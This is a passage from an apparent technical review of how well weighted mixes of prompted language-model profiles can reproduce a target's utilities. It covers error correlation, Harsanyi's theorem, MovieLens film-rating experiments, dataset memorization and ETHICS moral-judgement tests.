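Another useful baseline is to predict the same value for every item, such as the target's average on the fitted items. The paper compares the best single profile, the plain average and the two fitted mixes, but it doesn't include this baseline. The comparison matters most when the target's values are close together. In a separate simulation by the same researchers, the average ratings of well-known films ranged only from 0.70 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. On such films, a mix could have half the error of the best single profile and still be no better than predicting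 0.8 for every film.

### How many profiles are enough

The formula for the number of imperfect AIs that a plain average needs comes from Hoeffding's inequality. This says that the average of k independent scores between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2kε²). With N pairs of actions and states, the probability that at least one average misses by that much is at most N times as large:

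**probability of failure ≤ N × 2e^(−2kε²)**

With 1,000 pairs and an allowed error of 0.1, the right-hand side first drops below 5% at k = 530. So 530 independent, unbiased profiles are enough for 95% confidence that the average is within 0.1 of the user's utility on every pair.

The experiments had only 100 profiles. For 1,000 pairs, the same formula guarantees an error of no more than 0.23, which isn't very useful on a scale from 0 to 1. But the bound covers the worst case, where about half the scores are 0 and half are 1, and paraphrases of one instruction rarely disagree that much.

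The bound also applies to the worst pair, whereas the experiments measure the average squared error. For 100 independent, unbiased profiles, the expected squared error of the plain average is at most 0.25/100 = 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. Fitted weights can reduce the error further. The two drug makers' models matched the doctor exactly, even though two profiles are far too few for the formula.

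Both calculations assume independent errors, which are unlikely when all the profiles come from one model.

### When profiles make the same mistakes

Suppose a model overrates a famous but dull film under every prompt. Averaging more profiles won't correct this error. If every profile's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two profiles have correlation r, the variance of the average of k profiles is

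**σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)**

The second term shrinks as the pool grows, but the first stays the same. The variance of the average can therefore never fall below r times that of one profile:

| Error correlation r | Variance left with 10 profiles | Variance left with 100 profiles | Limit for a very large pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 20.8% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
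| 0.8 | 82% | 80.2% | 80% |

We can also express this as the number of independent profiles that would do equally well, k/(1 + (k − 1)r). As k grows, this number approaches 1/r, so when r is 0.5, even a thousand profiles do no better than two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best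 single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

Personas have similar problems. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied three personas, an advocate, a domain expert and a skeptic, that judged claims against evidence. Across all the tests, the advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.86 with the expert's and 0.52 with the skeptic's. The correlation between the advocate's and the skeptic's errors fell to 0.29 and 0.38 on two of the datasets, so the skeptical role did add something different on some material.

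*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared two sets of personas that judged the similarity of stories. The personas in the set with more distinct perspectives were less accurate individually, but their errors were less correlated (0.39 versus 0.46), and they gained more from majority voting. This supports choosing prompts for how they complement each other as well as for their individual accuracy.

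These three studies count right and wrong answers, so errors are less likely to cancel. Two judges who get a yes-or-no question wrong have made the same mistake, whereas one score can be too high and another too low, as with A and B. This may be why better weighting helped so little in Kohli's study, where it closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and independent judges.

Numerical answers can still share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models compress magnitudes when making rough numerical estimates, much as people's judgments of size drift towards the middle of the range. Increasing the total weight and adding an offset can undo uniform compression, but they can't correct a shared mistake about a particular film.

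Choosing the weights carefully doesn't remove the limit either. If all the profiles are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of at least r, the formula for the error of a mix shows that no convex combination can have less than r times the error of one profile. For films, the convex mix had about 29% of the best single profile's error. At least some pairs of profiles must therefore have had error correlations below about 0.3, which is low compared with most of the figures above. (This correlation is mᵢⱼ divided by the typical sizes of the two profiles' misses, so a generous prompt paired with a strict one lowers it, even if their preferences are the same.)

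### What no weighting can repair

In the earlier example of the generic drug, each company's model adds 0.3 to the value of its own drug and scores the others accurately:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Generic | Coin flip between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Model from drug A's maker | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Model from drug B's maker | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

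The last column is the expected utility of a lottery that gives the patient drug A or drug B with equal probability. Both models assign this lottery the same utility as the generic. Any weighted sum of their utilities also makes the two options equal, and adding an offset keeps them equal because it shifts both by the same amount. But the doctor prefers the generic by 0.15, so no mix can match the doctor's utilities exactly. Any mix must be off by at least 0.075 on one of the two options, so the smallest possible ε in that example is 0.075.

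The problem gets worse if both companies' models also lower the generic's utility to 0.60, because both then prefer the coin flip by 0.05. Adding their preferences with non-negative weights can never produce a preference for the generic. In general, if every profile prefers one lottery to another and the target prefers the reverse, no non-negative combination of the profiles fits the target.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a converse in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights, plus a constant. If the AIs are the members and the user takes the place of the group, this is the market alignment condition with zero error,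 except that the market alignment condition also requires the weights to add up to one.

Harsanyi thought a society ought to respect unanimous preferences, and he used the theorem to argue for a form of utilitarianism. But a user has no such duty to a set of AI systems. If every system on the market prefers a treatment that is bad for her, she should disagree with all of them. Whether she ever disagrees with a unanimous pool is an empirical question, which the prompt experiments test indirectly by measuring how closely a mix of profiles can fit a target.

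The theorem also shows how to find the source of a poor fit. When no non-negative combination with an offset matches the target, there are always two lotteries such that the target prefers one while every profile in the pool rates the other at least as high. Researchers can find such a pair from the errors of a non-negative least-squares fit with an offset. One lottery contains the items that the mix scores too low and the other contains those it scores too high, each with a probability proportional to its error.

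In the table, a best fit gives the two models equal weights and an offset of −0.10. The mix then scores drugs A and B 0.05 too high and the generic 0.10 too low. The first lottery gives the generic for certain, and the second is a coin flip between A and B, the same pair that revealed the problem.

With 1,000 films, the lotteries would contain many titles, and those with the highest probabilities would show which shared opinion separates the pool from the target. Researchers could then write a prompt for someone who disagrees with that opinion. They would need fresh items to test the enlarged pool, since they used the old ones to write the prompt. In the doctor example, the pool lacks a company that sells the generic. If that company's model adds 0.3 to the generic and scores drugs A and B accurately, the three models average 0.70, 0.50 and 0.75, and an offset of −0.10 makes the average match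 the doctor exactly.

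## Testing profiles on movie ratings and other recommendation tasks

Of the two experiments that vary prompts, only the film test uses human data as its target. The data are ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation service run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota. Its users rate films from half a star to five stars.

Collina and colleagues used the small version of the data, which GroupLens (2018) describes as 100,836 ratings of 9,742 films by 610 users, made between 1996 and 2018. GroupLens selected the users at random, and each had rated at least 20 films. The full version, according to GroupLens' *MovieLens Latest Datasets*, has about 33 million ratings by 330,975 users. GroupLens warns that both versions may change and aren't suitable for reporting research results. Repeating the test on one of its fixed benchmark versions would take little extra work, since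 the model would only have to score any films it hadn't already scored.

### The film test

Collina and colleagues kept the films with at least 20 ratings and used each film's average rating as the target. The average film in the small version has only about ten ratings, so this cutoff removed many obscure titles. GPT-4.1 mini scored the remaining films under the 100 rewordings of the average-viewer prompt, and the researchers converted its scores to a 0–5 scale.

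With all 100 profiles in the pool, the non-negative mix used about 26 of them and reduced the error by about 75% relative to the best single profile. The convex mix reduced it by about 71%. The plain average of all 100 did worse than the best single profile.

The target is a little noisy. If people's ratings of a film have a standard deviation of one star, the average of 20 ratings has a standard error of 0.22 stars. Even a perfect prediction of the film's true average would then have an expected squared error of 0.05. With 200 ratings, that error falls to 0.005, so it would make sense to give more weight to films that many people have rated.

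### Why the plain average failed

If the 100 profiles had independent errors that averaged to zero, their plain average would have about one hundredth of a typical profile's error. A single profile could beat that average only if it were more than a hundred times as accurate as a typical one, which is hard to believe when the profiles are all rewordings of one instruction. The film result therefore contradicts the simplest explanation of failed alignment, in which developers all aim at the user's values and make random errors, because many of the rewordings must have erred in the same direction.

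The fitted mix could still succeed because not all the profiles scored films too high. Suppose 90 prompts score every film 0.6 stars too high and 10 score every film 0.4 stars too low. The plain average is 0.5 stars too high, which gives a squared error of 0.25, while each of the ten strict prompts has a squared error of 0.16. Giving the lenient prompts 40% of the total weight and the strict ones 60% removes the error. If all 100 prompts had scored a film too high, every weighted average would have been too high.

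In this example, every prompt has the right preferences, and only the use of the scale differs. Such differences could explain part of the real result too, because the researchers compared the mix with profiles they hadn't rescaled. A simple check would be to rescale the plain average with a fitted multiplier and offset. If its error fell almost to that of the fitted mix, the weights were mainly correcting a shared scoring habit. If its error stayed high, the weights were doing something else, such as favouring prompts with more typical tastes.

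Shared scoring habits are common in other rating tasks. In *GUIDE* (2025), three general-purpose models rated research papers, with these results:

| | Average rating | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human reviewers | 5.13 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.04 | 0.44 |
| QwQ-32B | 6.17 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.40 | 0.32 |

Every convex combination of the three models has an average rating of at least 6.04, which is at least 0.91 points too high. Its ratings also can't be more spread out than those of QwQ-32B, whose standard deviation is less than half that of the human reviewers.

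The direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), Gemini rated videos lower than people did, with an average of 2.66 against 3.51, while Qwen put most of its ratings near the middle of the scale. Gemini's ratings still correlated more strongly with people's (0.38, compared with 0.24 for Qwen), so a researcher who chose between the models by average score alone could pick the one with less accurate preferences.

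### Fans of six genres

Collina and colleagues repeated the film test with 100 rewordings of the six genre-fan prompts. The fitted mixes again had much lower errors than both the best single profile and the plain average. This test is closer to the drug-company example, because none of its prompts is meant to describe an average viewer.

The target also has a problem, because people choose what they watch. Imagine that action fans give an action film 4.5 stars and a romance 2, while romance fans do the reverse. If 80% of each film's ratings come from fans of its genre, both films average 4 stars. Weighting the two kinds of fan equally gives both films 3.25, and no other convex combination comes closer overall. To match both averages, the weights would have to change from film to film, as the audience does.

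Raising the total weight to about 1.23 would bring both films to 4 stars, so some of the non-negative mix's advantage over the convex one could come from correcting for who chose to rate each film. This correction would improve the fit without bringing the mix closer to what a randomly chosen viewer would enjoy.

### What the model may already know

MovieLens is one of the most widely used datasets in research on recommendations, and a language model may have seen it in training. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, tested nine models on an older version with a million ratings. They gave each model a film's identification number and asked for its title, which a model could hardly know without having seen the data. They also asked for the next film in a user's history and, in a separate test, for recommendations:

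| Model | Titles recalled | Next films recalled | Users whose first recommendation was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 9.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.1% | 8.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 2.1% | 22.9% |

A recommendation counted as correct if the film was among those the researchers had held out from the user's history. The best conventional recommender made a correct recommendation for 4.1% of users.

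Di Palma and colleagues conclude that models that have memorized more of the dataset also make better recommendations. But Llama 3.3 70B recalled less of the dataset than Llama 3.1 405B on both tests, yet made better recommendations. Larger and newer models also have more general knowledge of films, which could account for much of the pattern.

Recalling a film's title is also different from recalling how people rated it, and the test of users' histories required only the next film, not its rating. Results also depend heavily on how researchers ask. Llama 3.1 8B recalled 3.8% of next films in that study. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025), a Llama model of the same size was given all but the last entry in each user's history and recalled the missing entry for only 0.03% of users.

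Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, used an automated search for better prompts. It raised the share of film records that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could reproduce to 26%, but the share for rating records stayed below 0.1%. They also tried to read the answers from the internal activity of a smaller Llama model. This separated real film titles from invented ones with 92% accuracy and did no better than chance on ratings. (Even the result for titles may only show that the model recognises real films.)

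So it seems unlikely that GPT-4.1 mini was recalling individual ratings. It didn't need them to predict an average, because reviews, awards and lists of great films contain a lot of information about which films people generally like. Di Palma and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled the titles of 89% of the most popular films and 64% of the least popular, and a model has probably also learned more about the reputations of popular films.

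Memory of this kind would help the best single profile as well as the mix, so it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the gap between them. But it does change what the gap means, because the 100 profiles may be distorted versions of one remembered consensus, and fitting the weights may remove some of the distortion. In that case, the target is close to the convex hull because the model had already memorized roughly what the target was. This would tell us little about a user whose preferences nobody has written about.

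*Benchmark Leakage Trap* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of direct exposure by deliberately training Vicuna-7B, an old open model, on 10% of the million MovieLens ratings, then building three recommenders on it. The chance that a recommender ranked a film the user liked above one the user disliked was 14 to 25% higher than for the same recommender without the leak. Adding data from other domains, such as news and sports products, lowered that chance. The exact sizes of these effects may be unreliable, because the main comparison reports the same result, 0.7823, for four different combinations of method and dataset.

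A better check for the film experiment would use films released after the model's training data ends. Researchers could also replace titles and actors' names with plot summaries, although a summary leaves out the acting. If the mix beats the best single profile by as much on unfamiliar films as on famous ones, its advantage probably doesn't come from the model remembering the consensus about each film.

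### From the average viewer to one person

An average rating isn't anyone's utility function. If half the audience gives a film five stars and the other half gives it one, the average of three describes nobody. The expected squared error for a randomly chosen viewer is the film's variance plus the squared error on its average:

**error for one viewer = variance of viewers' ratings + error on the average rating**

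With a standard deviation of one star, the variance is 1. A mix that reduced the error on the averages by 75%, from 0.4 to 0.1, would reduce the error for individuals by only about 21%, from 1.4 to 1.1. To do much better, the researchers would have to fit different weights for different people.

In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025), adding a user's past reviews to their past scores improved language models' ranking of new items in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. A review can explain a score. Two people may both give a film three stars, one because it was too long and the other because it was too violent, and they should get different recommendations.

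*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) used Llama 4 Scout to summarise each user's ratings as a description of their taste, then to judge films the user hadn't rated based on that description. One summary describes a user who prefers films with "complex storylines and themes" and dislikes films that "lack depth", which could describe a large share of film fans. If prompts based on such summaries produce similar profiles for everyone, they will mostly reproduce the consensus again.

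A small number of human ratings can correct predictions made in this way. Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, built personas from individual users' MovieLens histories and asked three Mistral models to predict how each user would rate new films. The aim was to work out which of two films has the higher average rating. In its simplest form, the correction adds the average miss among people who have rated a film to the average prediction for everyone else:

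**corrected average = average prediction for the others + average of (real rating − prediction) among the raters**

For example, if the model's predictions are 0.4 stars too high on average for 50 people with known ratings, and its predictions for the others average 3.9, the corrected average is 3.5. The full method also multiplies the predictions by a factor estimated from the data, which is close to zero when the predictions are useless. This method can correct a bias that every profile shares about one film, which no reweighting of the profiles can do, but it needs some human ratings of that film.

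### Asking the person

Another approach is to ask people what they want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called their version generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GPT-4 questioned a participant for up to five minutes, then predicted which online articles that person would like to read. The test compared these predictions with the participant's own independent judgments of the same articles.

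GPT-4 could generate questions about whether a person would read an invented article, yes-or-no questions about their interests, or open questions, such as what draws them to a hobby. Answers to open questions can resolve ambiguities that examples leave. For instance, a few liked articles about tennis may not show whether someone follows the professional circuit or wants to improve their serve.

The study had 388 participants across article recommendations, moral questions and rules for valid email addresses. For articles, the interviews worked better than having people label examples for the same length of time, and open questions did especially well. Yes-or-no questions worked better than descriptions that participants wrote themselves in every domain, although the moral sample was too small to be sure of the result there. People disagreed enough to make the test meaningful, with an average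 uncertainty of 0.77 bits per answer, equivalent to a question that splits people about 77 to 23.

People sometimes described their own preferences inaccurately. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A prompt that faithfully repeats what a user says may therefore produce an inaccurate profile, and the way to check is to compare the profile with the user's choices.

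Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 personas, which imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions. GATE used only one predictor per person, but the answers it collects could help choose profiles for a mix. A short interview might show that someone cares about dialogue and hates violence, which would narrow 100 profiles to a handful before fitting began.

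### Learning values or surface features

A model can predict someone's choices correctly without learning the reason for them. Suppose a viewer gives high ratings to several quiet animated films and low ratings to several loud action films. The viewer may value quiet storytelling or may like animation, and a profile describing either taste would fit the ratings. The two profiles make different predictions only when the viewer chooses between a quiet live-action drama and a loud cartoon.

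In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem by showing a model examples of choices between AI assistants in which a value always went together with a surface feature. For instance, a user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that prioritises justice and writes informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that prioritises justice. Predicting the informal assistant means the model followed the value rather than the style.

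On average, the nine models followed the value in 30% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4.1 mini, which Collina and colleagues also used for their film profiles, did so in 23%. More examples didn't help, as the average was 31% with five examples and 30% with 20 or 40. Telling models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. All nine models are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

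The low rate isn't necessarily a mistake. The value and the style predicted the earlier choices equally well, so nothing in the examples shows which one the user cared about. When Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their material with people, they correctly predicted 91% of choices, but these people had been told which value the user preferred. The check therefore doesn't show what people would infer from the choices alone. The benchmark does show that the models strongly favoured style by default.

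Adding models to a pool may not remove this default. If two models each followed the value 30% of the time, independently, they would agree on about 58% of questions, but the actual models agreed on 74%. Varying the prompts could help more, because a researcher can write one profile for someone who loves quiet films of any kind and another for someone who loves animation, rather than leaving the preference unspecified.

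Ordinary cross-validation wouldn't show which of these profiles should get the weight. If quiet films in the dataset are usually animated, quiet films held out at random will usually be animated too, so the wrong profile will predict their ratings nearly as well as the right one.

### A stricter test

A stricter film test would fit weights for individual viewers and measure the error on their later ratings. The 610 users in the small MovieLens dataset have rated 165 films each on average, but some have rated only 20. Fitting on the first four fifths of those 20 would leave 16 ratings to set 100 separate weights, which is far too few. Researchers could start each viewer with the weights that fit the whole population and adjust them only as far as that viewer's ratings justify. They could also use only six to ten very different profiles instead.

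The results should compare the mix with simple alternatives. One predicts each film's average rating among other users. Another predicts the viewer's own average for every film, which *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* used as a baseline. That paper also used matrix factorisation, a standard method that learns a short list of numbers for each user and each film and multiplies the lists together to predict a rating. If personal weights don't predict ratings better than the film's average among other users, the prompts have captured the film's reputation and nothing about the viewer.

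The researchers should pick some of the test films themselves, so that the ratings don't depend on what people chose to watch. The best picks, such as quiet live-action films and loud animated ones, would separate features that usually go together. A few dozen participants could each watch several films, or rate trailers if full films would take too long. Researchers could also use the ratings from real genre fans in Collina and colleagues' market simulation to check whether a model prompted to act as an action fan scores films as actual action fans do.

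Finally, the test should measure the quality of recommendations as well as squared error. Otero and Parapar note that people usually see a ranked list, not predicted scores, and that more accurate scores don't always produce a better list. For example, a mix that scores every film one star too low still recommends the right ones, but one with a small average error can recommend badly if its few large errors are all on films near the top. Participants could choose a film to watch that night from the top picks of the mix, the best single profile and the plain average. Their choices would show whether the lower error matters to them.

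## Testing profiles on moral judgements

In their moral test, Collina and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to produce both the profiles and the target, whereas the target in the film test came from real viewers. They treated the model's scores under one prompt as the user's utility function, then checked whether a mix of its scores under other prompts could reproduce them.

### The ETHICS dataset

The scenarios come from ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short examples. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced it to test whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgments. It has five parts:

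| Part | What the model has to judge |
| --- | --- |
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable |
| Virtue ethics | Which character trait a person's behaviour shows |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong |

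The examples are meant to be clear-cut. For the short commonsense scenarios, paid workers wrote one story in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't. Other workers relabelled the stories, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing.

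The workers lived in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels, so even these easy cases get slightly different answers in different countries.

The utilitarian part already involved learning a utility function. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on ranked pairs of situations with the Bradley-Terry formula, and RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, ranked 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs correctly. Its individual utilities were less sensible. It assigned a utility of 15.2 to winning $100,000 but only 14.9 to winning $101,000, and it rated a half-full cup above a half-empty one.

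### Scoring 1,000 scenarios

Collina and colleagues used 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS but not the human labels. GPT-4.1 mini scored the scenarios from 0 ("definitely wrong") to 100 ("definitely right"). Its scores under the original everyday-person prompt were the target, and the profiles came from 100 rewordings of that prompt.

With all 100 profiles in the pool, the non-negative and convex mixes both had about 52% less error on held-out scenarios than the best single profile, though the non-negative mix used only about 18 of the profiles. The error fell steadily as the pool grew, but each new profile helped less than the one before.

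The non-negative mix did slightly better than the convex one for films, but the two tied on moral judgements. The tie suggests that rescaling all the scores together helped little, which makes sense when one model produces both the target and the profiles on the same scale.

The fit could still have corrected differences in how extreme the scores were. Suppose the original prompt scores a theft 5 and a rescue 95. One rewording scores them 15 and 85, and another scores them 0 and 100. A mix with one third of the weight on the first rewording and two thirds on the second matches the target exactly, although all three prompts agree about which act is wrong. On clear-cut scenarios, much of the error could come from such differences. Researchers could check by counting how often the mix and the best single profile fall on the opposite side of 50 from the target.

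When the researchers built the pool from the six moral roles instead, the fitted mixes again had much lower errors than both the best single profile and the plain average. This result is more impressive because only the "everyday intuitionist" closely resembles the person in the target prompt.

### What a target made by the model can show

Suppose a user scores actions by a consistent but hidden rule, and a hundred developers each try to capture it in a prompt. The test shows that a weighted mix of their attempts can predict the user's scores on new scenarios much better than the best single attempt.

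This test can't show that the mix matches people's moral judgements. If GPT-4.1 mini judges white lies too harshly under every everyday-person prompt, the target contains the same mistake, and a mix that repeats it counts as accurate.

Averaging profiles could roughly halve the expected squared error. Suppose each score is the sum of a judgment that the model makes under every wording and an independent effect of the particular wording, and that this effect has a variance of 0.01. The target scores include a wording effect too, because they come from the original prompt. A typical profile then differs from the target by the effects of two wordings, so its expected squared error is 0.02. Averaging 100 profiles nearly removes their wording effects but leaves the target's, which reduces the error to about 0.01.

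Now suppose the target comes from people, and the model's shared judgment differs from theirs by a mean squared error of 0.02:

| Source of the target | Error of a typical profile | Error of the average of 100 | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, original prompt | 0.020 | 0.0101 | 50% |
| People | 0.030 | 0.0201 | 33% |

The size of the second reduction depends on the invented numbers, but the shared error of 0.02 remains no matter how many rewordings the researchers add. In the first row, averaging halves the error even though the model may contain no information about people's values.

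The plain average did poorly in the real experiment, whereas in this calculation it would be about as good as any fitted mix. Some rewordings must have been consistently closer to the original prompt than others, or have made errors that offset each other, and fitting the mix picked out those rewordings.

Other researchers have used the human labels in ETHICS. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had four open models label scenarios by searching for answers that were consistent and predicted each other well. Mistral 7B's answers matched 96% of the human labels for commonsense morality but only 60% for utilitarian comparisons, so how closely a model agrees with people can depend on the kind of moral question.

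The labels would be an awkward target for scores, though, because they only divide the commonsense scenarios into "clearly wrong" and "not clearly wrong". Making toast isn't wrong, for example, but few people would call it "definitely right".

### Noise in the target

A target made by a model can be noisy too. If it consists of one sampled answer per scenario, it is partly due to chance, which no mix of profiles can predict. Suppose the best single profile has a true error of 0.008, the mix has 0.003, and noise in the target adds 0.002 to both. The measured errors are then 0.010 and 0.005, so the mix appears to reduce the error by 50% when it actually reduces it by 62.5%. Noise in the profiles makes the improvement look larger instead, because a mix averages it out. Calculating expected scores from the model's probabilities for both the target and the profiles would solve both problems.

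The choice of the original prompt is also partly arbitrary. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* concludes that moral judgments are not stable properties of a model alone, so another description of an everyday person could have produced a different target. Researchers could test whether the improvement depends on the original wording, without new calls to the model, by treating each of the 101 prompts as the target in turn and fitting the other 100 to it. If the improvement is usually near 52%, it doesn't depend on that wording.

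For a harder version of the same check, researchers could use the role prompts and try to fit the utilitarian's scores with a mix of profiles from the other five roles. A good fit would show that a mix can reproduce a moral outlook that none of its prompts specified.

### From clear cases to real dilemmas

Recent models agree with most of the ETHICS labels, whatever the prompt. Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, compared ten prompting methods on models from four companies. The methods included asking directly, giving examples, assigning a role and having the model correct its own answer. The models also judged dilemmas from Scruples, a dataset of real conflicts that people had posted on Reddit:

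| Model | Best accuracy on ETHICS | Best accuracy on Scruples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% | 59% |

Scruples has five verdicts and ETHICS has two, which explains part of the gap. On ETHICS, the three best methods for each model were within about a percentage point. Mixing them could hardly improve the verdicts because they already agree on nearly everything. The two longest methods used ten to twenty times as much text as a short role prompt and were less accurate on both datasets, so elaborate prompts aren't an obvious way to build a better pool.

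People often disagree about real dilemmas, and a single label hides this. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, kept the whole distribution of answers. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, with 51,776 human verdicts and the reasons people gave. They asked each of ten models for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, then compared the shares that found the behaviour acceptable:

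**gap = | share of people − share of the model's answers |**

For example, if 60% of people accept the behaviour and the model accepts it in 85% of its answers, the gap is 25 percentage points. The GPT models did best, with an average gap of 25 points. Claude models averaged 28 points, as did prompts that gave the model an age and gender. A council of all the models, which is close to an equal-weight mix, reduced the gap to 22 points.

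Models matched people well when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap between models and people rose to about 30 points for the council and 34 for the GPT models, because the models tended to keep giving the same verdict. ETHICS excludes these divided cases, so a good fit on ETHICS is weak evidence of a good fit on them.

### Prompts with values taken from people

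Russo and colleagues then tried prompts that gave the model different values to consider. They sorted the values in people's reasons into 60 types, such as honesty, autonomy and child welfare. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values in models' reasons, compared with 35.2% in people's.

For each topic, the researchers estimated how often people appeal to each value. For each verdict, they drew a small set of weighted values from this distribution and told the model to judge with those values in mind. One prompt might stress honesty and another compassion. The collected answers are a mix of responses to different role prompts, weighted by how often people mention each value. In their experiments, Collina and colleagues instead set the weights by fitting the scores themselves.

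The average gap fell from 22 points with the council to 8 with the profiles. Some of the value frequencies came from comments on the same dilemmas, so a test on 300 new dilemmas is better evidence. In that test, the gap fell from 24 points to 11. Profiles built from half a dozen broad moral categories, such as care and loyalty, didn't improve on the council.

On dilemmas with little agreement, the gap fell from 31 points to 5, but this result should be compared with a model that splits its answers evenly on every dilemma without reading it. If 50 to 60% of people chose the more common verdict on each of these dilemmas, that model would never be off by more than 10 points. Its average gap would be about 5 if the human shares were evenly spread over that range. Such a model would do very badly where people agree, so the lower gap across all the dilemmas is more convincing.

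The human shares are also noisy. Each dilemma has 32 verdicts on average, so the standard error for an evenly divided dilemma is about 9 percentage points. Commenters on an English-language advice forum may judge differently from other people.

### Comparing average attitudes

Some tests compare how much models agree with general statements to how much people agree on average. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which has nine statements rated from 1 to 7. Five measure impartial beneficence, the view that we should help everyone equally even if it requires personal sacrifice. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, such as letting innocent people die to save more lives. The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged over six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed.

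Most models rejected instrumental harm more strongly than a sample of 282 people did, and most endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly. The larger models tended to be closer to people on beneficence.

The results also show whether a weighted mix of models can match the human averages, which were 3.65 for beneficence and 3.31 for harm. Eleven models gave consistent answers on both scales. The nearest single model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 3.13 and 2.97. A mix with three quarters of the weight on Claude 3 Opus and a quarter on Yi-6B, a small open model that scored 5.37 and 3.72, scores 3.69 and 3.16. That is much closer, but the human average lies just outside the convex hull of the eleven models, so no weighted mix of them reaches it. Matching two averages is also an easy test, since a mix could pass it and still disagree with people about individual cases.

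*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier survey, MoralChoice, which tested 28 models on 687 scenarios with a clear answer and 680 ambiguous ones. The survey had no human answers for the ambiguous scenarios. In the clear scenarios, most models chose the commonsense action. In the ambiguous ones, most were uncertain, but GPT-4 and early models from Anthropic and Google had definite preferences and largely agreed with each other.

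Scherrer and colleagues also combined answers from different prompts. They asked each question in six forms z and calculated the probability of an action as

**P(action) = Σ p(z) × P(action given form z)**

The weights p(z) add up to 1, so this is a convex combination of six profiles. The researchers weighted the forms equally because nobody knows how often users would ask in each way. They point out that other weights could lead to different conclusions.

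### Steering one model to a moral perspective

A population average may not describe any individual, so researchers also try to make a model judge from a particular moral perspective. Prompts can shift its verdicts. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), personas with authoritarian right-wing politics blamed the author of a dilemma the most, and libertarian left-wing personas the least. Older personas were harsher than younger ones, and male personas harsher than female and nonbinary ones. All but one of the models blamed authors more than people did, so a pool of personas for one of these harsher models would need to include some lenient ones.

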